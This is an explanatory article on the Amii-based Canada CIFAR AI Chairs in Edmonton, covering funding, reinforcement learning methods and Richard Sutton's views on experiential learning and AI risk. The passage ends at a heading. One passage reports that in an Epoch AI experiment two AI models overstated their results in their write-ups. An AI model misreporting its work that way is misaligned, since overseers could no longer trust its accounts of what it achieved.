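# The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at Amii in Edmonton and their views on AI

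## Who the Edmonton chairs are and what they work on

The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) is a nonprofit in Edmonton and one of Canada's three national AI institutes, alongside Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The Alberta government and the University of Alberta set it up in 2002 as a machine learning centre, and it took its present name in 2017. Many of its researchers hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a multi-year award of federal research money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto charity, runs the programme. Edmonton's speciality is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

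The Edmonton chairs include Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling, Martha White, Adam White, Patrick Pilarski, Marlos Machado and Alona Fyshe, all professors at the University of Alberta. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argues that machines must learn from their own experience instead of from human text, that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced, and that people should accept AIs as their successors. The other chairs do not necessarily share his views on catastrophe and succession.

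### Who pays, and until when

The institutes nominate candidates, and CIFAR makes the appointments after a review. A chair lasts five years and pays for research and for training students. Much of the money is spent on people. Csaba Szepesvári, another Edmonton chair, said in *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (Brooks, 2025) that it let him support more postdoctoral researchers and spare his students some of their teaching work.

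The federal government funds the chairs. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government put up $125 million in 2017 for the first phase of its AI strategy, which included the chairs, and in 2021 promised CIFAR another $208 million over the ten years to 2030–31. The institutes get separate money to help businesses use AI research.

Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, reported on 21 May that CIFAR had committed the last $24 million of the $162.2 million it administers for the programme. The money funded 42 new and renewed chairs, at an average of roughly $570,000 each, and brought the national total to 143. Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026) reports that 32 of the 42 are affiliated with Amii.

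In Hemmadi's article, CIFAR's Elissa Strome said that all the current posts had funding until at least March 2027, apparently when the oldest awards begin to lapse. But the chairs that CIFAR renewed in May 2026 run to 2031. When Strome spoke, the government had not yet decided whether to grant a July 2025 request from CIFAR and the institutes for another $186 million to carry the programme to 2036.

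On 4 June 2026 the Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which promises to expand the programme from 130 chairs to nearly 200. The starting figure is odd, because CIFAR had counted 143 chairs in May, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* uses 143. But the "roughly 70 more" appointments that McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* only make sense from a base of 130. By mid-October CIFAR was appointing again. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) mentions six new chairs, and McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* places the programme under the new strategy. These appointments presumably draw on new money, since CIFAR had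 spent its old allocation by May.

So the programme looks safe past March 2027. Individual awards are less certain, because the June promise sets the number of chairs but gives no end dates, and anyone whose term finishes in 2027 still needs a renewal. The outlook for basic research funding is also mixed. In *Budget 2026*, Bains (2026) judged that the federal budget of 5 November favoured commercially oriented research and strategic industries, without comparable new money for foundational programmes. Alberta also funds Amii, and Kervin (2026) reported the province's contribution in July in *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research*.

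### Who holds a chair now

In *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, published on 21 May 2026, Davidson (2026) lists Bowling, Machado, Pilarski and Sutton among the renewed chairs. Adam White's renewal, reported by Brooks, came in April 2025 and extends his term to 2030. CIFAR's online roster listed Fyshe under Amii in late July 2026. Martha White is a longstanding chair, but she is on neither list of renewals, so if she still holds the post, her term dates from a different round.

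Sutton is most likely still a chair, although he founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026, two months after his renewal. The renewal can't settle whether he has kept the chair since, but chairs can also hold company posts. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia had recently co-founded a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, when CIFAR renewed his chair in the same batch, and CIFAR's roster shows other chairs with affiliations to Anthropic, Cohere and DeepMind. Sutton already had an outside job before he founded Oak Lab. In April 2026, Amii's *Richard S. Sutton* listed him as a chair, the institute's Chief Scientific Advisor and a research scientist at Keen Technologies.

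### How reinforcement learning works

Most of what these people do makes sense only with a few basic concepts in hand.

The learner is called an agent, and everything outside it is its environment. At each moment the agent receives an observation, such as a sensor reading or the position on a chessboard, and takes an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures how well it is doing at that moment and so defines its goal. In chess the reward could be 1 for winning and 0 at every other time. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy.

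Learning means changing the policy so as to collect more reward in the long run. This is harder than going for the biggest reward available right now. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate gets nothing for it on that move, and a player who grabs material may be walking into a trap. What the agent needs is some estimate of how much reward is still to come, and the value function supplies it. Write s for the agent's present situation, or state, and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards that follow. The value V(s) is the agent's prediction of

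r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. With a good value function, choosing well becomes fairly easy: prefer actions that lead to states of high value.

But where does a good value function come from? One could play the whole game, see who won, and then correct the prediction for every position along the way. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. It rests on the fact that correct predictions have to agree with one another. The value of a state must equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A beginner's predictions will fail that test all the time, and each failure is something to learn from. After every step the agent makes this correction:

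V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- V(s) is the current prediction for the state the agent has just left.
- r is the reward that arrived on the step.
- s′ is the state the agent has landed in, and V(s′) is its prediction there.
- γ is the discount from above.
- α (alpha) is the step size, a small number that sets how far each correction goes.
- The arrow means "replace the old value with this one".

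The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new prediction and the old.

Suppose a chess program's value function predicts the chance of winning. It rates a position at V(s) = 0.50, an even game. The program moves, the opponent replies poorly, and the program rates the new position at V(s′) = 0.70. Nobody has won yet, so r = 0. A chess game always ends, so the program needs no discount and γ = 1. The error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. With α = 0.1, the program raises its rating of the earlier position by a tenth of the error, to 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.52.

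Now suppose that the program blunders thirty moves later and loses. A method that uses only the final score would compare 0.50 with 0 and lower the earlier position's value to 0.45, although there was nothing wrong with that position. The temporal-difference update instead assigns the loss to the moves around the blunder, where the predictions fell sharply. However, 0.70 is itself only a guess, and early in training it may be a terrible one. The method still works because real rewards eventually correct the predictions for the last positions of a game. Those predictions then correct the ones before them, and over many games the corrections reach the opening.

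(Chess has far too many positions for a table with one number each. Practical systems use a neural network to compute V(s), and the same error adjusts the network's weights instead of a table entry.)

### From prediction to machines in the world

Sutton named temporal-difference learning and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). In one experiment, a walker starts in the middle of a row of five squares and steps left or right at random until it falls off an end. Falling off the right end counts as 1 and off the left as 0, and the task is to predict the outcome from each square. (The correct predictions are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.) Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tested temporal-difference learning against the conventional rule, which compares every prediction with the final outcome. When he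 presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, the conventional rule did worst of all, even though it finds the best possible fit to the outcomes in the training set. The outcomes of only ten walks depend a good deal on chance, and the conventional rule fits that random variation too. Temporal-difference learning also uses how the squares connect to each other, which carries over to new walks.

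Sutton developed much of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor at the University of Massachusetts. He later moved to Edmonton, where the university gave him a $6.75 million AI programme to launch and he founded its Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence lab, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*. Sutton and Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the field's conceptual and algorithmic foundations. *Rich Sutton honoured with Turing Award for major contributions to AI* (Davidson, 2025) put the prize at US$1 million and noted that the chief science advisors of all three national institutes were now Turing laureates.

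Much Edmonton research starts from the observation that the r in the update need not be a reward. If r is a sensor reading instead, the agent learns to predict that sensor's future. Such a prediction is called a general value function. Martha White, Adam White, Machado and colleagues tried the idea on a working drinking-water plant. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah, Martha White and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulties: the readings drift with the seasons, sensors behave differently, the plant switches between modes of operation, and much of what matters is not measured. The researchers first trained their agents on logged data, then ran them on the data stream as it would arrive in use. Predictions learned by temporal differences had a lower overall error than the usual kind, which forecasts a sensor's reading a fixed number of steps ahead.

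Their other comparison matters more for Sutton's arguments about AI in general. An agent that kept learning after deployment predicted better than one that was trained on the same logs and then frozen. The comparison covered only one plant, and the agents made predictions without controlling the valves or the chemical dosing. Still, the result is what one would expect when last year's data is a poor guide to this year's water. Adam White has since moved on to control in another setting. He told Brooks about a project that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the lighting in a vertical farm, with a large team of students building the hardware and software.

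Pilarski applies the same kind of prediction to artificial limbs. A powered prosthetic arm usually takes its commands from electrical signals in the remaining muscles, and there are often fewer usable muscles than joints to move. Users commonly have to cycle through a fixed list (hand, wrist, elbow) until they reach the right joint, which is slow and takes attention. *Application of Real-Time Machine Learning to Myoelectric Prosthesis Control* (Edwards, Dawson, Hebert and colleagues, including Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested a system that learned to predict which joint the person would want next and moved it to the front of the list. One person with an amputation and one without did a simple task with a robotic arm, and three able-bodied people did a harder one. In both tasks, the adaptive list reduced the number of switches and the time spent switching. The study tested only five people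 with a laboratory arm, not a prosthesis worn all day, but the system learned while they were using the arm, with no separate training phase.

Machado's best-known result involves a full agent, one that acts as well as predicts. Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access, and each balloon had to stay near the people it served. The balloons had no propellers, so they could steer only by rising or sinking into a layer of air where the wind blew in a more helpful direction. Bellemare, Candido, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to do this. Machado, then at Google, was on the team. In the terms above, the observations were uncertain wind estimates and the balloon's condition, the actions were to go up, go down or stay, and the reward was high whenever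 the balloon was within 50 kilometres of its station. In a 39-day trial over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the controller Loon's engineers had designed by hand.

Seven points is a solid gain over a system that was already in commercial service. All the trial and error happened beforehand in a simulator built on historical weather records, and the finished policy then flew unchanged. The result is a success for learning from reward, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to learn in flight. Alphabet, Loon's parent, closed the company in 2021. Machado's other long-standing subject is exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try things whose results it can't yet predict. Exploration is riskier in a real balloon than in a simulator because a bad experiment may lose the aircraft.

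### Poker, and a chair from another field

Bowling works on games, especially those with hidden information. In poker, unlike in chess, the right play depends on cards a player can't see and on what the player's own bets reveal, so a good player has to mix actions unpredictably. Bowling's group developed a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself an enormous number of times. At every decision point, the program keeps a running total of how much better it would have done with each alternative action. This total is called the action's regret, and the program plays actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies the program has used approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

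Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin completed this work for one version of the game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). The two-player game with fixed bet sizes has about 14 trillion distinct decision points, counting those that differ only by a swap of suits as the same. Their program ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Even a perfect opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game against the strategy it produced. They called the game "essentially" solved because a person could play against the strategy for a lifetime and be unable to tell it from a perfect one.

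When players may bet any amount, the game becomes much too large for that treatment. Moravčík, Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2017), with Bowling as senior author, got around this in *DeepStack*. Their program looks only a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting situation, which is again a value function, adapted to hidden cards. The network learned from randomly generated poker situations, not from records of human play. Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played the program, and eleven completed the 3,000 games the researchers had asked for. DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin. This is very strong evidence that a machine can reach expert level without copying experts. But poker, unlike a water plant, has complete, written rules and lets a program easily play itself billions of times.

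Fyshe's main subject is how brains and computer models represent the meaning of language, rather than reinforcement learning. Language models, including the large ones, represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. In *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning* (2014), Fyshe, Talukdar, Murphy and Mitchell asked whether recordings of brain activity could improve these lists. Using scans of people thinking about 60 concrete nouns, they built a model that had to account for both the text statistics and the brain recordings with a single list per word. These lists matched people's judgements about the words more closely than lists learned from text alone. They also generalised from one person's brain to another's, and from one scanning technique to another.

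That experiment suggests that text, at least as the fairly simple models of 2014 used it, leaves out part of what people know about ordinary things like houses and hammers, and that some of the missing part can be measured. The experiment involves no agent, action or reward.

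## The case for learning from experience instead of human data

The agents at the drinking-water plant predicted better when they kept learning than when the researchers stopped their learning. Sutton thinks something similar is true of intelligence in general. In his view, a machine becomes intelligent by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting for as long as it runs, and text written by people can replace only part of that process.

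### The bitter lesson

The argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into their program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Then progress stalls, and a cruder method that can use far more computing power overtakes theirs. Because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, a method that can use more of it beats one that needs people to keep having good ideas in the long run.

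The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries themselves, instead of building in what researchers have already discovered.

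Sutton doesn't claim that the lesson is a law, which a handful of examples couldn't establish. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he called it an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next 70 years.

Sutton's current use of the essay also departs from what it said in 2019. The essay argued against relying on knowledge that researchers wrote in by hand. It counted speech recognition as a success for learning, even though the successful systems learned from huge sets of recordings of people. Three years later, *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) listed human-labelled training sets among the things that do not scale. People who cite the essay in favour of ever larger language models are therefore not misreading it.

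Sutton himself thinks language models partly follow the lesson and partly go against it. They turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, as the lesson recommends, but they did it by absorbing human knowledge, and the supply of that on the internet is finite. He predicts that systems that get fresh data from their own experience will overtake them. If he is right, language models will be another example of an approach built on human knowledge being overtaken.

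### What Sutton thinks language models lack

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Sutton told Patel that such a model mimics people, who have a model of the world, but doesn't have one itself. He said it can predict what a person would say but not what would happen. Patel disagrees and thinks these are the best world models anyone has built.

Sutton also objects that language models have no goals. He follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which word comes. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing for the model to say. A reinforcement learner can check whether it chose the right action, because the right action is the one that brings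 more reward.

Patel pointed out that a language model can sensibly guess how a user will reply. Sutton answered that the model doesn't change when the user says something unexpected. Its developers have frozen its weights, the numbers on the network's connections that store what it has learned.

Of these complaints, only the one about frozen weights fully holds up. The complaint about goals applies to a model trained only on text, but companies also train language models with reinforcement learning, where the reward supplies a goal in Sutton's sense. Sutton also said that the next word is what the model ought to say, not a prediction of how the world will respond. That is fair for a chatbot in use, but during the first phase of training the model has to predict everyone's words, including replies, and each wrong guess changes its weights.

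Sutton also appeals to nature. Nobody shows a baby which muscles to move to make a sound, he argues, and squirrels learn a great deal without going to school. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He may be right, but the fact that animals can develop intelligence without human data doesn't show that a machine with access to that data should do without it.

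### A world too big to teach in advance

Sutton thinks frozen weights are a problem however much a model already knows. His reason is the big world hypothesis, which he set out in 2024 with his former student Khurram Javed. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two explained that the world contains other agents, and that two equally large minds can't fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. The best approximation is one fitted to the part of the world the agent is in, and nobody can know in advance which part that will be, so the agent has to keep learning once it gets there.

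New employees, for example, become useful by learning how their company works and what its particular clients like, rather than what the average client likes.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the idea with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a wide enough range of simulated worlds should be able to cope with the real one straight away.

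When Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked Sutton about synthetic data (training material that a program generates), he called it a big mistake because any simulation is microscopic compared with the world. She replied that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulators, with good results. Javed answered that engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and repaired it, and asked why the agent shouldn't do that itself, with a model it learns. It's a good question, but in asking it he concedes that simulators work when people are willing to keep repairing them. Loon's balloon controller learned entirely in a simulator and then outperformed the hand-built one over the Pacific.

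The premise also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Sutton draws. Even if an agent must adapt on the job, it could do so by taking notes or keeping the conversation so far in view, without changing its weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection, arguing that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. Javed accepts that some learning can live in such a record. But he and Sutton argue that the deep part of learning, the forming of new concepts, happened in the weights and has to continue there. Javed's example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. How far good notes can replace that kind of relearning is an empirical question that the big world hypothesis doesn't settle.

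### The Alberta Plan and OaK

The Alberta Plan, by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, is a five-to-ten-year research programme for building an agent that could operate in a big world. The agent learns from ordinary experience, meaning only its observations, actions and rewards. It has no special training period and runs the same processes at every moment.

The agent has four parts. The first two are the familiar policy and value function. The third, perception, turns the stream of observations into a state, the agent's summary of its current situation. The fourth, a transition model, predicts what state and reward will follow an action.

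With a transition model, the agent can plan. It predicts the result of an action, uses the value function to estimate how good that result would be, and adjusts its policy without taking the action.

The plan has twelve steps. The first six cover learning without a model: finding useful features (the signals a network computes from its inputs), predicting, and choosing actions. The next three bring in planning, along with a first complete prototype. Step 1 gives a flavour of the method, which is to take the simplest setting in which a problem arises and solve it there properly. A learner with fixed inputs has to track a target that drifts over time, and after each example it corrects every weight:

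wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) xᵢ

Here y* is the correct answer, y is the learner's answer, xᵢ is one of the inputs and wᵢ is that input's weight. The rule looks like the temporal-difference update, except that the step size α now has an index because each weight has its own. The program learns to make the step size large for inputs that matter and small for irrelevant ones. Most weights would then barely change, which Sutton believes is half the solution to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new erases something learned earlier.

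Steps 10 and 11 are the ambitious ones, and they lead to the design that Sutton calls OaK. An agent that plans one muscle twitch at a time will never plan a trip to the airport, so it needs larger units of behaviour, and it has to invent them itself. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives the sequence. Imagine a delivery robot in an office building:

1. It constructs a new feature out of its existing signals, say one that is high whenever it stands in front of a lift.
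2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature high, without giving up too much ordinary reward on the way.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, in this case "go to the lift".
4. It learns a model of the option: where the robot will end up, and how much reward it will collect or lose in getting there.
5. It plans with that model, stringing together "go to the lift" and other options instead of thousands of turns of a wheel.

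All of this runs continually. OaK also keeps score of which features and options prove useful, and throws out the others to make room. (Step 12 turns the result into an assistant that enlarges a person's own abilities, which is close to Pilarski's work on prostheses.)

No one has built the whole system. In 2022, "The Alberta Plan for AI Research" called perception perhaps the least understood component and said it was still unclear how to plan well in general. Sutton told Sequoia that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. Taken literally, that's wrong, since DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game it played and used it to search. Javed promptly narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered for itself, which is what OaK would add.

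### Networks that stop learning

An agent that learns throughout its life needs a network that can keep learning, and standard networks are bad at this. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave a network a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks didn't get harder. The network got up to 88% correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. It had lost the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting what it had already learned.

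In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Sutton and his colleagues also used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated ant to walk. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, though nothing in its environment had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt.

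Inside the networks, many units had gone dormant or become copies of one another. A new network starts with random weights, and that variety gives learning something to work with. Training gradually uses it up. The remedy, continual backpropagation, puts some back. It keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and Σ|w| adds up the sizes of its outgoing connections. Every so often the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it fresh random input weights. The outgoing weights start at zero, so the newcomer can't disturb what the network already does, and for a while the algorithm protects it from replacement. In the last layer of the object-recognition network this happened about once in 200 updates. That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity entirely.

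Dohare and colleagues concluded that ordinary gradient-based training is not enough and that lasting learning needs some randomness. In their own tests on the picture pairs, however, a standard penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Such a penalty was not enough on the 100 objects, where the network that failed already had one.

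Dohare and colleagues couldn't systematically study whether large language models lose plasticity, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In one of their side experiments, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity and the largest still lost some, so size may help.

Machado and Dale Schuurmans, another Edmonton chair, took part in a later test. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, much as a pattern can live on the grid of Conway's Game of Life. However large the agent grows, the world that contains it is larger. The researchers gave agents the aim of seeking out experience that is hard to predict without learning but predictable with it. They scored each agent on how much continued learning reduced its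 errors compared with a copy that had stopped learning. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to keep this up. Deep linear networks managed it and did better as they grew, but they are too limited to replace the usual ones. The task was also artificial, and it can't show that continual learning is necessary, because the score rewards nothing else. The test is still useful as evidence that the 2024 problem had not gone away.

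### Oak Lab

Sutton has sought to pursue this programme at several organisations. He and Bowling co-founded DeepMind's Edmonton office. Soon after it closed, he announced plans for OpenMind Research, a non-profit meant to carry out the Alberta Plan (Taproot Edmonton, *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*, 2023). He later worked at Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack. On 13 July 2026, he and Javed said they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need a thorough reworking (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data.

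The long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, since keeping a trillion numbers in memory would probably use more than 20 watts alone. He and Sutton are counting on progress over five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve 100-fold in ten years, so reaching 20 watts by then would require a 2,000-watt version to be possible now. Javed thinks the right algorithm could run on less than 2,000 watts today. They haven't shown one that does, and at Sutton's rate, efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years.

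Sutton's broader timelines are less bold than his wattage figure. In March 2025 he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. In the Sequoia interview he said he hoped for much better continual deep learning in the next couple of years and that a complete, self-maintaining mind was within reach, but he gave no new odds. He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated, without any measurement, that fluent use of language is 20% or a quarter of intelligence. These remarks show that he objects to treating language models as the whole of AI, not to the models themselves.

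### Can a language model be the starting point?

In his main reply to Sutton, Patel agrees that future systems will learn mostly from experience, but asks why they can't start from a language model. A system that starts by acting at random almost never solves a hard problem, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A model trained on text about how people approach such problems will solve some of them, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. In an October 2025 follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel added that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other and complementary.

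Sutton has never said that this is impossible in principle. He argues from history that people who start from human knowledge get attached to it, and then methods that scale better overtake them. He has one very good example in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and was stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can easily play it a million times, and it's hard to see what the equivalent would be for running an office.

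By 2026 the two sides had moved closer than the podcast titles suggest. Javed told Sequoia that Oak Lab accepts any amount of training before release and objects only to stopping there. He said the coding company Cursor already updates the weights of two of its products from users' behaviour, though in large batches pooled from many people. The remaining disagreement is technical. Javed doubts that his algorithms could take over the training of an existing language model, because a network has to learn how fast each weight should change while it is learning everything else. If he's right, developers would have to train a new foundation model from the beginning. Patel's route would be possible if someone found a way to convert an existing model.

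### What the proofs of 2026 show

In 2025, Patel asked Sutton whether language models trained with reinforcement learning had a goal, since they had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said mathematics was different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the empirical world. He repeated the point at Sequoia, saying that in games and mathematics the rules for getting from one step to the next are already known.

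Since then AI has solved far harder problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimisation problems have good approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed it in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). At least the main result of each proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

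Sutton made his exception a year before these results, so he didn't invent it to explain them away. The results don't refute what he says about learning an unknown world, but they do show that systems built on language models can do more than mimic people, since nobody had written these proofs for them to copy.

Sutton could fairly reply that the credit belongs to reinforcement learning. Developers commonly train reasoning models by letting them attempt problems, grading the attempts automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. The models behind these proofs very likely learned this way, which counts as learning from experience in his sense. But they did so after first being trained on human text, which is the approach Patel described and Sutton rejected. So Patel was right about mathematics. A system that began without human text might do even better, as AlphaZero did, but for now that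 is a guess.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), tests something closer to the kind of problem Sutton has in mind. Epoch asked two models to invent a method for training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Inventing such a method requires running experiments and learning from them, because it can't be deduced from axioms. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

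Sutton would predict this pattern, but it comes from a single task, and the experiment doesn't isolate his explanation. The models may have failed because their weights were frozen or because they chose poor experiments, and letting their weights update would not necessarily improve their choice of experiments.

### Which other chairs agree

Bowling and Pilarski are co-authors of the Alberta Plan, which states that methods relying on human input typically don't scale and are "not a research priority for us". It also describes its approach as contrary to a field focused on prepared training sets and human assistance. But the plan dates from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is presented as a consensus on joint work that doesn't limit what each author does individually. It doesn't commit either man to what Sutton said about language models three years later.

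Machado and Schuurmans, with Lewandowski and colleagues, state the big world premise when they call the physical world a clear example of a world bigger than any agent, but they do not add the verdict on language models. Rupam Mahmood, another Edmonton chair, states flatly with Dohare and colleagues that deep learning does not work where learning must continue. Martha White and Adam White helped produce the water-plant result, which fits the case for continual learning but is a finding about one plant rather than a claim about intelligence. Fyshe's experiment on brain recordings supports neither side on whether machines should learn from human data.

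## Sutton's case against AI doom, and where his colleagues stand

An agent that learns from experience can find ways of getting reward that nobody taught it. Sutton sees this as the approach's great attraction. Many other researchers worry that a very capable agent of this kind might pursue something its makers never intended, and that they might not be able to stop it. Since winning the Turing Award in March 2025, Sutton has dismissed such fears in interviews and talks. His reasons are mostly political, and some are much stronger than others.

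### What Sutton says about fear and control

In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* (2025), Sutton said, "The doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown." Doomers are people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. He most fears that people will make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that fellow researchers were contributing to this.

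He does accept some dangers. He told BetaKit that people should be afraid of others believing what ChatGPT and similar tools tell them, though he blamed gullible users rather than the technology. He also said he wouldn't work on military AI.

In September 2025 he went further and questioned the motives behind the fear. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him telling a conference that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" stoke it. Some surely do benefit, but AI companies also benefit when people aren't afraid, and Sutton has since founded one. In any case, a fear can be justified even if some people benefit from it.

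His main argument is about power. At Amii's Edmonton conference in May 2025, he described calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as centralised control driven by fear. Hemmadi reported that he compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs (*Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, 2025). In Singapore two weeks later, he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He warned that the authorities in charge could abuse their power and become authoritarian, or simply get in the way of everyone's lives.

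That September a journalist in Heidelberg asked Sutton about proposals for a United Nations framework on artificial general intelligence. Markova (2025), in *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton*, reports that he strongly opposed them. He called it "far too early for regulation about AI", asked for "permissionless innovation" and described his views as libertarian. He also asked who would be in control if someone were to be, and suggested it might be the US government or Donald Trump.

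"Far too early" is a bold claim for someone with his timelines. In July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040, Jin (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Governments often take years to write a law and put it into force, so a 10% chance within four years seems a good reason to start.

Sutton's alternative is decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals and deal with one another for mutual benefit. His model is a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates. He said in Heidelberg that nations already live like this. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded, is meant to work the same way. It will give away all its research so that no country can control it. Giving research away fits badly with his refusal to work on military AI, because armies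 can read it too.

### Who holds power, and what the agent wants

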